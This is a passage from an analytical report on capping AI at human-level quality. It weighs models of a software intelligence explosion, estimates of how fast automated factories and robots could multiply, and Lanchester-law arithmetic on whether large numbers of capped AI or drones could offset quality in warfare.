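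Ord thinks an explosion would plausibly go through several phases. Growth rates would climb while AI shortened the cycle, stay high once the cycle could get no shorter, and fall as AI approached some limit. The minimum cycle length differs widely between kinds of improvement. Finding a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades, designing a better training run takes months, and rewriting the software around a model can take seconds.

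A cap might shorten the cycle, because some efficiency gains don't require a new model. Engineers can replace the code that runs a model on its chips much faster than they can train a successor. But such gains have less room to grow. Cunningham and colleagues note that code already running at half of a chip's possible speed can at most double its speed. They also expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves one part of the system and then stalls on another. If two necessary processes each use half of the computing and AI makes one 100 times as efficient, the chips do only 1.98 times as much work (1 / (0.5 + 0.005)).

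An assessor could ask AI companies how long their cycles take. Ord suggests that governments require leading companies to report this.

### Two conditions for an explosion

The research equation treats all researchers as identical. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that enough weak researchers could then match any strong one. The paper splits AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the research output per unit of computing power on those tasks.

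Tadepalli finds that a software intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the number of AI researchers doesn't grow. Each condition has its own returns, and both have to be above 1:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

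capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. The growth rates are continuous, so a rate of 0.92 means a quantity grows by a factor of e^0.92, or 2.5, in a year.

Tadepalli pools four estimates of efficiency growth and gets a rate of 0.92. Research effort, judged by staff numbers at leading AI companies, has grown at a rate of 0.86. Efficiency returns are therefore 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07.

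No one has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the human-only share from METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days, which is a rate of 1.93. About 46 percent of that growth came from better software and the rest from more computing power. From the lengths of METR's tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work, which corresponds to a factor of 1.31. Capability returns are then

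(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

or 3.45 before rounding the inputs.

| | Estimate | 95 percent interval | Simulations in which it is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Each of the 200,000 simulations draws every input at random from its plausible range. Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect how much published estimates differ. A more robust result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations.

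The rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs together. The lowest estimate Tadepalli cites is 0.09 a year, which would make efficiency returns about 0.1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls roughly 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, though part of that comes from cheaper hardware. If software accounted for even a fivefold annual gain, efficiency returns would be 1.9 (ln 5 / 0.86). An assessor who can get only one new number from AI companies should ask for the rate of efficiency progress.

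Tadepalli concludes that a government trying to slow AI should target efficiency first. At the central estimate, cutting efficiency returns by about 6 percent would be enough to prevent an explosion, while capability returns would have to fall by about 70 percent. Most proposed caps restrict only capability, which can work in this model only if the cap is strict enough to leave some research to people permanently.

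### Freezing the human share of research

If capping AI at the quality of a median worker lets it do some research tasks but permanently keeps it from doing the others, the share of tasks that only humans can do stops shrinking. Capability returns then fall to zero, and acceleration can't sustain itself however efficient AI becomes.

It can fail at a very high level, though. If AI does a share α (alpha) of research tasks and *L* is the number of human researchers, research capacity can never exceed

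*L* / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

With σ at 0.61, the exponent is 1 / 0.39, which is about 2.56. If AI does half of the tasks, the ceiling is 2^2.56, about 6 times the capacity of the human researchers alone. If it does 90 percent, the ceiling is 10^2.56, about 370 times that capacity.

A company needs enough AI researchers to get near the ceiling. If it has *X* of them for each human researcher, its capacity compared with human researchers alone is

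(α^(1/σ) × *X*^(−*k*) + (1 − α)^(1/σ))^(−1/*k*), where *k* = (1 − σ) / σ

The formula holds if α is at most *X* / (1 + *X*). In the last column of the table, *X* is 1,000, which is modest for a company that employs thousands of researchers and could run millions of AI ones.

| Share of research tasks AI does | Ceiling (human researchers alone = 1) | With 1,000 AI researchers per human |
|---|---|---|
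| 50% | 6 | 6 |
| 75% | 35 | 31 |
| 90% | 370 | 210 |
| 99% | 130,000 | 960 |

Leading companies already have enough computing power to get nearly all of the possible gain in the first two rows. In the last row, more chips or better efficiency would still help enormously.

More capacity doesn't speed up progress in proportion, because of duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, research capacity of 370 makes progress about 19 times as fast at first. Harder ideas then slow it down again. If β is also 0.5, so that *r* is 1, growth is back at its original rate once efficiency has risen by the same factor as capacity. The time this takes, in years, is

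(1 − *R*^(−λ)) / (β × *g*)

where *R* is the rise in capacity and *g* is the original growth rate. With *g* at 0.92 and capacity at the ceiling from the first day, efficiency rises 370-fold in about two years, compared with nearly six and a half years at the original rate. When AI does only half of the tasks, efficiency rises sixfold in about 15 months instead of two years. After that, growth keeps slowing unless the company hires more people.

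So a cap that froze automation at 90 percent would prevent an explosion in the strict sense, but for two years it might be hard to tell the difference. One that froze it at 50 percent would keep AI research fairly close to its present pace.

These ceilings depend heavily on σ. As σ rises from 0 to 0.83, Tadepalli's range, the ceiling at 90 percent automation rises from 10 to about 760,000. Nobody has measured σ well for AI research. The direction of the result seems much more reliable than any of the numbers.

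### Returns when capped AI can do all the research

A top-expert cap might leave no research tasks to people. Efficiency alone then decides whether progress accelerates, and Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 is almost exactly at the threshold. (Tadepalli's model always keeps some tasks human, so it isn't designed for this case, but the efficiency estimate doesn't depend on that.)

Chan and colleagues study full automation directly and are more confident of an explosion. They take their values of *r* from Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three fields of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest estimate is for language models, and only its 90 percent interval, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. If *r* stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed research, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

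That speed depends on a high value of λ, which averages 1.40 over the three fields, while β averages 1.01. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, as if they helped one another more than they duplicated one another's work. This is hard to believe of millions of copies of one model. Setting λ to 1 and keeping *r* the same raises the time from 17 months to about 23, so the conclusion still holds but is less dramatic.

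A second reason to prefer an estimate close to 1 when judging a cap is that Ho and Whitfill measured the fall in computing needed to train a model of a given ability, whereas the size of a capped workforce depends on the computing needed to run one. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows whether the two have similar returns. They also warn that past estimates may be too high, because AI companies were adding chips rapidly and some of the apparent software progress may have needed those chips. Tadepalli's main source does measure the cost of running models, but only for a small set of open models over about a year and a half.

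Diminishing returns are one of four frictions that Chan and colleagues discuss. The others are a shortage of computing power and data for research, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. A cap would change some of these. The case that experiments will run short of computing power is strongest if they must grow with the largest training runs. Under a cap, developers would have less reason to make those runs larger, and as efficiency improved, the same chips could support more experiments. Data might also be less of a problem, since human examples are good enough to teach human-level work. But tasks that AI can't do at human level would stay with people indefinitely, whereas an uncapped developer could hope that the next model would manage them.

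### Limits on working in parallel

All these models assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this is implausible. A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes no matter how many engineers it adds, because they have to try improvements, look at the results and try again.

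Trammell therefore adds another quantity, parallelization technology, which covers whatever lets people or AIs divide research, work on the parts at the same time and combine the results. Examples include a simulator that lets engineers test many factory layouts at once and software for coordinating teams of AI agents. At any given time, this technology limits how many researchers a field can use, and researchers beyond that limit add nothing until someone raises it.

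The outcome depends on how quickly the limit rises. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the usual predictions hold. If it rises more slowly than their number but faster than technology in general, there is still a slower explosion. If it rises more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate. Trammell doesn't know which is right and says researchers have barely studied the question. One possible test is to give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and record when extra agents stop helping.

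How far numbers can replace quality matters more for capped AI than for uncapped AI, because a developer with capped AI can add research effort only by using more workers or faster ones. Suppose a project takes 12 months, with nine months of work that researchers can divide among themselves and a three-month training run. Unlimited AI researchers could finish it in a little over three months, or about four times as fast. Making each of them think ten times as fast would hardly help further, because the training run would still take three months. A better researcher might have chosen an experiment that needed a shorter run.

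Copies of one model share knowledge easily, so Trammell expects a large one-time gain in coordination when AI takes over from people. But copies also tend to miss the same ideas, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could still make their AI researchers more varied under a quality cap, and this may be one of the best investments available to them.

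### Novices and leading scientists

Tadepalli gives Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, as an example of a researcher whom numbers can't replace. The standard equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and Chan and colleagues also doubt that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers could replace one genius.

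The claim is convincing for some parts of research and weak for others. As with proofs, numbers help most where a computer can check the answer, such as when novices try thousands of settings to make a program faster. They help much less with inventing a new type of model. Cunningham and colleagues mention a lack of "taste", a sense of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, as a reason why AI might still need people.

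Tadepalli's own model addresses only part of the problem. In it, novices can no longer replace Radford across all of research, but within any task that AI can do, many adequate results still count as much as a few excellent ones. If taste means doing a task superbly, rather than being able to do it at all, the model overstates what capped researchers can achieve.

How much this matters depends on where the cap lies. AI researchers capped at the level of a median worker are the novices in the example, while those capped at the level of a top expert are copies of Radford. There is no direct evidence on whether thousands of Radfords could do what someone better than Radford would, but humans produced all of science until very recently, so human quality is clearly enough for a great deal of progress.

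A recent experiment suggests that AI is still worse than people at inventing training methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI, describes a test of whether AI agents could invent a method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, and their best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement.

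The test covered only one invention and a few models, with far fewer than a million agents, so it can't show that adding agents never helps. But it does measure the relevant ability, finding a new idea without human direction, and a lack of computing power doesn't seem to have been what limited the agents. If they were mostly trying variations on the same few ideas, running 1,000 times as many agents would probably have brought much less than 1,000 times the benefit.

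Inside AI companies, by contrast, people and AI work together, and METR estimates that Anthropic's AI has improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate is uncertain, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives its range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets the same findings as showing that Anthropic has already passed the point that its safety policy calls dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had said only that it might do so soon.

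The two results are consistent if AI now does most of the work of research while people still supply many of the ideas. A frozen human share would matter most in that situation. However, Anthropic's AI was getting better as well as more plentiful during this period, so the doubling doesn't show what larger numbers alone would have achieved.

### Whether capped researchers would break the cap

The human share may already be small. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says people make only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in its work with Claude, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training a smaller model on its own. A share of decisions isn't a share of tasks, but if people did 5 percent of research tasks, the ceiling would be about 2,200 times human capacity. A cap imposed now might therefore freeze the human share too late to restrain AI research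 much.

AI researchers wouldn't need to be superhuman to design a superhuman system. People have built programs that beat every person at chess and programs that have proved theorems mathematicians could not. A large team of AI researchers, capped at the level of the people who built those programs, could presumably do the same unless a rule barred them from such work.

It would also be difficult to confine capped models to research on efficiency. A method that halves the computing needed to train a capped model also allows a developer to train a better model with the computing it has. Even if the developer never does so, employees, rivals and thieves can use the method. Cunningham and colleagues point out that efficiency gains could accelerate while a hard ceiling held AI's abilities in place. In that case, the gap between what developers were allowed to build and what they knew how to build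 would keep widening.

The cost of breaking the cap would fall at the same rate. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that better software halves the computing needed to train a given model about every four and a half months. After nine halvings, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $2 million. That takes a little over three years at the present pace, but they calculate that it would take 17 months with fully automated research. By then, thousands of companies could afford to train a model that only a few can afford now.

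## Estimating how fast factories and robots could multiply

AI engineers could design a new factory in days, but people or machines would still have to build it. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) study what happens when AI can direct physical work and robots can do it. Automated factories could then build more factories and robots, which would build still more, a process they call an industrial explosion.

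They expect it to start later than an explosion in software and to go more slowly at first. Robots probably double in efficiency every one to four years, while AI algorithms take a year or less. A company with a perfect humanoid robot would also need years to make millions of them. They describe three stages:

- **AI-directed human labour.** People do the physical work. AI plans it, watches through cameras and microphones, and advises each worker.
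- **Autonomous robot factories.** Machines do all the physical work, including making more machines. No single robot has to copy itself, as long as all the factories together can reproduce everything in them.
- **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build things at a very small scale. Small things are faster to build, which is one reason bacteria multiply faster than elephants.

### Tenfold output with human hands

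The estimate for AI-directed labour multiplies three gains. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, so good advice might double each worker's output. The best-run firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI could take up manual work, which might double output again. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10.

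This estimate is probably somewhat high, because the extra workers would have to share the existing machines. In the growth formula used earlier, four times as much effective labour raises output by a factor of only 4^0.7, or about 2.6. Multiplying this by the threefold gain from better management gives a total increase of about 8 times.

Davidson and Hadshar suggest in *The industrial explosion*, a forum summary, that the tenfold gain could come within a few years. Output would grow by 58 percent a year if the gain took five years, or by 12 percent a year if retraining and regulation stretched it to 20. Either way, the gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

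### A year for the first doubling of robots

Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long the stock of robots would take to double with today's physical technology.

One estimate by Davidson and Hadshar starts from US manufacturing, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that value took the form of new factories and machines, manufacturing would reproduce its own capital in about two years (5.4 / 2.6). The calculation ignores human workers, who account for roughly half the costs, but it also ignores that automated factories could run day and night. Davidson and Hadshar then credit "superhumanly smart" AI managers with shortening the time by a factor of two to four, which gives a year or less.

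The other method starts from how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots requires new factories, which would be extremely expensive to build in weeks. Allowing for this raises the estimated doubling time to between one and two years. Taking human office work out of the cost of making robots might halve that, to about a year. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method.

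### Nine doublings in five years

Manufacturers usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. If robots become half as expensive to build, the same factories can build twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Good data for robots don't exist, so Davidson and Hadshar look at other industries. Across the whole economy, costs halve after production doubles about three times. For chips, costs have halved with a fifth of a doubling, while in some branches of agriculture it takes ten doublings. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that halving the cost of robots will take one to five doublings.

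Suppose the first doubling takes one year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings.

| Doublings completed | Robots (start = 1) | Years with constant technology | Years with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 64 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 512 | 9 | 5.25 |

After 5.25 years there are 512 times as many robots as at the start. With constant technology there would be about 38 times as many (2^5.25). If improvements arrived gradually instead of in steps, the number of robots would grow 512-fold in only 3.8 years.

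The learning rate makes a large difference. Nine doublings take two years if the growth rate doubles after each one, and seven years if it doubles after every five. The length of the first doubling matters just as much. If it took two years instead of one, all the times in the table would double.

If the sequence continued without limit, it would produce infinitely many robots after six years, so it must break down at some point. Davidson and Hadshar use the doubling times of animals with brains as a rough limit on speed. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks, and fruit flies in days. The two researchers put the maximum number of humanoid robots at around 10^14, which is how many 5 percent of Earth's sunlight could power if each robot used as much energy as a human body.

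### What human-level AI could do at each stage

Davidson and Hadshar assume a world that "already has greatly increased cognitive capabilities", so their estimates don't directly apply to a world where AI is capped at human quality.

AI-directed labour seems to need little that a cap would forbid. The gains come from raising average workers and firms to the level of the best existing ones, which got there without AI. A top-expert cap would allow all of these gains. Under a median-worker cap, AI couldn't manage firms as well as the best managers. If the gain from better management fell from a factor of 3 to 1.5, the total gain would fall from a factor of 12 to 6.

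AI at the level of top experts could plausibly give robot factories much of the help that Davidson and Hadshar expect from superhumanly smart managers, because they base their estimate of that help on differences between average and excellent workers and firms. The doubling time of two years, which leaves out this help, therefore fits a cap at the level of the median worker better than one at the level of top experts.

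*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) provides better evidence. It assumes AI that can do the cognitive work people do, but no superintelligence or new technology. Binder combines official tables of what about 400 US industries buy from one another with data on each industry's equipment to calculate how fast the whole system could reproduce itself if it reinvested everything.

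Binder's technical account, *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, estimates that an automated economy would grow 59 percent a year if its plants ran as hard as they could in an emergency. Output would then double in ln(2) / 0.59, or 1.2 years. If the plants ran every hour of the week, it would double in nine months. Setting aside some output for people to consume lengthens these doubling times to between 1.2 and 2.2 years.

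These results depend little on the cost of AI. Binder's central case implies about $3,300 of computing equipment per worker, roughly half the middle estimate based on tokens per task. Even if computing and robot bodies both cost ten times as much, the economy would double in just over two years with plants running at today's rate. Growth is much faster than in the earlier calculation based on the cost of AI workers, mainly because Binder's economy reinvests far more and makes mostly machinery, metals and buildings.

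Human-level control also seems to be enough for skilled physical work. Binder notes that people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. In those cases the machine was already good enough and the skill came from a person. (The strictest cap could still cause trouble, since industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over 50 years.)

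The learning curves would also apply under a cap, because they come from industries that people ran. Smarter engineers might learn more from each robot. If they learned ten times as much, and the growth rate doubled with every three doublings in the number of robots, robots would multiply about 2.2 times as fast (10^(1/3)). AI engineers capped at human quality would reach that speed after the number of robots had grown tenfold, which takes two or three years in the example. That delay would be useful, but the factor of ten is only a guess.

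A median-worker cap could matter more if it left some production tasks to people. Binder calculates that if people had to do one task in 20, production could still grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people could move to that task from the 19 automated ones. At one doubling a year, that growth would take a little over four years. Binder expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then, but a cap might forbid that.

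Smarter-than-human AI would probably matter most in nanotechnology. Living cells show that tiny machines can copy themselves, but nobody knows how to make ones that could build a modern economy. Large numbers of human-level AI researchers might eventually work it out, though they would have to run many of their experiments in sequence. It therefore isn't safe to assume doubling times of days or weeks under a cap, but growth could be explosive even with slower doubling.

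Binder's doubling times describe an economy already made up mostly of robots and heavy industry. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects the first doubling of total output to take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but had said "very little about its likelihood". That seems right, because the calculation gives the maximum growth rate for an automated economy, and actual growth would depend on how much its owners chose to build.

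### Robots in late 2026

Robots are still far from running factories on their own. In July, Parada (2026) wrote in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that most robots still did narrow, repetitive jobs, either following fixed programs or under a human operator's remote control.

Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced a newer Google DeepMind model in November. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids took metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, succeeding 96 percent of the time. Google DeepMind didn't disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or whether the robots kept pace with the line. If the 96 percent refers to single brackets, a robot that handled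 1,000 a day would get about 40 wrong.

*谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) quotes Apptronik's chief executive as saying that performance improved markedly after a few weeks of extra training and fell only slightly on the real production line. If new jobs take weeks to teach, training shouldn't delay factories much. But the model is less impressive at general household tasks. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026) reports that in laboratory tests it closed a toolbox lid in 93 percent of attempts, took down a hanging mug in 75 percent and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52 percent. The previous model had never managed the lid or the dustpan.

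According to Binder, general-purpose language models already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs, and hobbyists have connected them to homemade robots. Other systems, trained on recordings of people operating machines by remote control, can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with simple grippers.

Few useful robots exist. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates robot production in 2025 and how quickly it has been growing.

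| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The humanoid trend is unreliable because it starts from so few robots, and most buyers want them for research or marketing. To estimate production under serious demand, Denain and Rivière suppose that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Since they assume ordinary human engineers and managers, their forecast suits a capped world quite well. It may be too low for such a world, because it leaves out the extra AI engineers and the robots that help build robots.

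Making ten million robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. A robot that works around the clock replaces about four full-time workers, so roughly 860 million robots could match the hours of the world's 3.6 billion workers. If production reached 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled every year, manufacturers would have made that many by late 2036, ignoring robots that wear out.

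### Minerals, energy, permits and missing suppliers

Rapid growth would use up the best mineral deposits. Copper is probably the most important case. The average ore mined today contains about 0.5 percent copper, down from 2 percent in 1900. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* estimates that an economy ten times as large would need ore with about 0.15 percent, which takes 3.3 times as much mining equipment per tonne. Below about 0.1 percent, extraction becomes far harder because the copper no longer forms separate mineral grains. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, and mining is such a small part of the economy that Binder expects scarcer metals to take only about 2 percentage points off a growth rate of 79 percent. One commenter doubted that gold and silver, which electronics need, would be so easy.

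Davidson and Hadshar add that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or better ways to mine. That history is less reassuring for an industrial explosion, which might give people only one or two years to adjust to each doubling, compared with 23 years at 3 percent growth.

Oil limits growth more than metal does. People have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and building four times today's stock of buildings and machines would use up most of the rest. Coal could last much longer, but burning it would do terrible damage to the climate. Binder calculates that an economy running on solar, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double. A commenter objected that the four hours of battery storage in the model wouldn't make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed. More storage would slow growth further,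 though Davidson and Hadshar think total energy use could eventually grow 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold.

Construction ties up machines and materials before they produce anything. Binder's 1.2-year doubling time already includes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Because builders add materials gradually, an average wait of six months corresponds to about a year of construction. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* gives each industry its own delay and gets nearly the same growth rate. A year of construction is typical of China, but Denain and Rivière find that new factories usually take two years or more in Western countries. Converting an existing car plant can take as little as six months.

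Permits could add years to that. If the economy doubled every year and each application took three years to review, officials would have to consider plans for an economy eight times the current size. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder argues that output could double about yearly even under heavy regulation, because investors would build wherever governments let them and countries that refused would fall behind. This makes a worldwide halt unlikely, but it doesn't show that any particular country would allow growth at full speed.

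A shortage of one specialised part could also limit production. For humanoids, that part is currently the precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small motor move a heavy limb. If robot makers bought the world's entire supply, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think suppliers could expand output 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged, because making reducers doesn't require clean rooms or the precision of chip manufacturing.

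Advanced chips are a more serious problem. Commenters on Binder's technical account suspected that chip factories would hold back the whole economy because they have long lead times and need specialised machines. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that companies could make up for long lead times by building more chip factories, but admitted not having studied the question in detail. The commenters have the stronger case for the first few doublings, because only a few suppliers know how to make the machines, so companies couldn't immediately get more by spending more. A chip shortage would also limit both the AI and robot workforces, since robots need chips to run the AI that controls them.

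## Assessing military advantage from large numbers of human-level AI

A government with millions of AI workers could assign many of them to its armed forces, even if none is better than a good officer, engineer or hacker. How much it would gain depends on which resources the work lacks.

| Use | Scarce factor | What a large capped workforce would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Control of drones | Numbers | The drones themselves |
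| Arms production | Numbers | Factories, materials and chips |
| Weapons research | Quality, and time for tests | Faster tests |
| Analysis and planning | Speed | Facts that nobody has collected |
| Cyber operations | Quality up to a threshold, then numbers | A way into the best-defended networks |

### Lanchester's laws

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published the best-known method for weighing numbers against quality in battle. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) derives its two main laws.

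Suppose Red has *R* units and Green has *G*. Each Red unit can destroy *r* enemy units a day, and each Green unit can destroy *g*. If every unit can see and aim at an enemy, a side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

d*R*/d*t* = −*g* × *G* and d*G*/d*t* = −*r* × *R*

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *r* × *R*² − *g* × *G*² stays constant throughout the battle. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness times the square of its numbers, which gives the square law its name.

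If Red has three times as many units of equal quality, its strength is 9 against Green's 1. The difference of 8 stays constant as both sides take losses, so when Green has no units left, Red still has √8, or about 2.8, of its original 3. At that ratio, 3,000 drones would destroy 1,000 equally good ones and lose only about 170.

The linear law covers fire that nobody can aim at a particular unit, such as artillery shelling a wide area. A side's losses then also depend on how many of its own units are there to be hit:

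d*R*/d*t* = −*g* × *G* × *R* and d*G*/d*t* = −*r* × *R* × *G*

Now *r* × *R* − *g* × *G* stays constant, and Red ends with 2 of its 3 units. The force of 3,000 drones would lose 1,000 of them. Hand-to-hand fighting along a line gives the same result, although *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) covers it under a separate linear law.

The square and linear laws differ in how well numbers make up for skill, which is the important difference for a cap on quality. Three times the numbers offset a ninefold disadvantage in quality under the square law, but only a threefold one under the linear law. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) likewise states that a fairly small increase in numbers can balance a lack of skill under the square law but not under the linear law.

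Even under the square law, numbers are an advantage only if the units fight together. In MacKay's example, 1,000 Green units face 2,000 Red ones, and each Green unit is three times as effective as a Red one. If all the units fight at once, Red wins, because its twofold advantage in numbers is squared, and 4 is more than 3. But if Green can fight 1,000 Red units first and the other 1,000 afterward, Green wins both fights and still has about 580 units.

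MacKay also shows that the strength of a mixed force is its average effectiveness times the square of its total number of units. By that rule, adding 100 unarmed decoys to 100 armed drones doubles the force's strength (0.5 × 200² = 20,000, compared with 1 × 100² = 10,000), assuming the enemy can't tell them apart.

### How well the laws fit past battles

*The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a reanalysis of the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima in which the square law accounts for 99 percent of the variation in the data for the American side. But the linear law accounts for 90 percent of the same variation, so a good fit to one battle is weak evidence for either law. Researchers got poor fits with all the basic versions of the Lanchester model for the battle of Kursk between German and Soviet forces in 1943. Killing rates there changed over time, probably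 because both sides used the terrain and adapted their tactics.

Studies of many battles are more discouraging. Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, analysed 60 engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944 and compared them with Willard's earlier study of battles from 1618 to 1905. Both studies estimated a number that should be 0 if the square law holds, 1 if the linear law holds, and in between for a mixture. Willard got values from −0.27 to −0.87, and Fain got −0.59. Taken literally, a negative value means troops become deadlier as they suffer casualties. The ratio of forces didn't predict the winner well in either set of battles.

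Fain got somewhat more sensible results after sorting the engagements by how well the defender had prepared. Defenders in fortified positions killed at almost three times the attackers' rate. Fain tentatively concluded that tactics matter a lot and that analysts had often neglected them.

Using data from the Battle of Britain, the Pacific war and Korea, Horwood, MacKay and Price find in *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat* that air combat doesn't follow Lanchester's square law, although he expected it to. Johnson and MacKay (2011), in *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain*, estimate that doubling the number of German flights multiplied British losses by about 2.3 (2^1.2) but also multiplied German losses by about 1.9 (2^0.9). German losses rose because more attackers gave the defenders more targets, so doubling the attack raised the ratio of British to German losses by only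 about 23 percent.

MacKay expects the square law to fit battle data poorly, because it describes constant slaughter without tactics, and people in that situation rarely collect accurate daily figures. Good figures more often describe a series of small engagements. Hartley's analysis of many battles implies that strength rises with numbers to the power of only 0.7.

| Assumption | Strength of 3 units against 1 | Units left out of 3 |
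|---|---|---|
| Square law (power of 2) | 9 | 2.8 |
| Linear law (power of 1) | 3 | 2 |
| Hartley's fit (power of 0.7) | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The best-fitting exponents vary so much between battles that MacKay considers such models of little use for predicting any particular battle. An assessor can still calculate the advantage with each exponent, and should treat the ninefold advantage as the optimistic end of the range.

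If only one side keeps to a quality cap, a few very effective units may face a huge force. MacKay points out that these units can find targets easily, while most of their opponents have nobody to shoot at. The smaller force may then win the early stages, even if the square law predicts that it will lose.

### Cheap aircraft against better ones

RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, has studied how AI might change four contests in warfare: numbers against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) advises the US military to look for uses of AI that exploit mass and deception.

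ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* reports a RAND example in which one side has 300 advanced aircraft that shoot down nine opponents for every loss, and the other has 950 cheaper drones. Under the square law, the strengths are 9 × 300² = 810,000 and 950² = 902,500, so the drones win narrowly. Germany's Me 262 jet had the same nine-to-one advantage over the American P-51D in 1945, and RAND suggests that this is about the best a side can achieve against a sophisticated opponent.

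RAND also estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. If each of the 300 advanced aircraft cost as much as a J-20, all 950 drones would cost about as much as 200 of those aircraft.

ScienceBlog writes that the cheaper swarm wins "every time", but that is true only if a force's strength rises with its numbers to a power of at least 1.9. Under the linear law, the advanced aircraft have a strength of 2,700 against the drones' 950, and they win with about 190 aircraft left. The drone side would need more than 2,700 drones to win, which would cost as much as about 570 advanced aircraft. Given Horwood and colleagues' findings on air combat, the example is a poor argument for mass in the air. Mass would be the better buy under either law if each drone cost less than a ninth as much as an advanced aircraft, because the same budget would then buy more than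 nine drones per aircraft.

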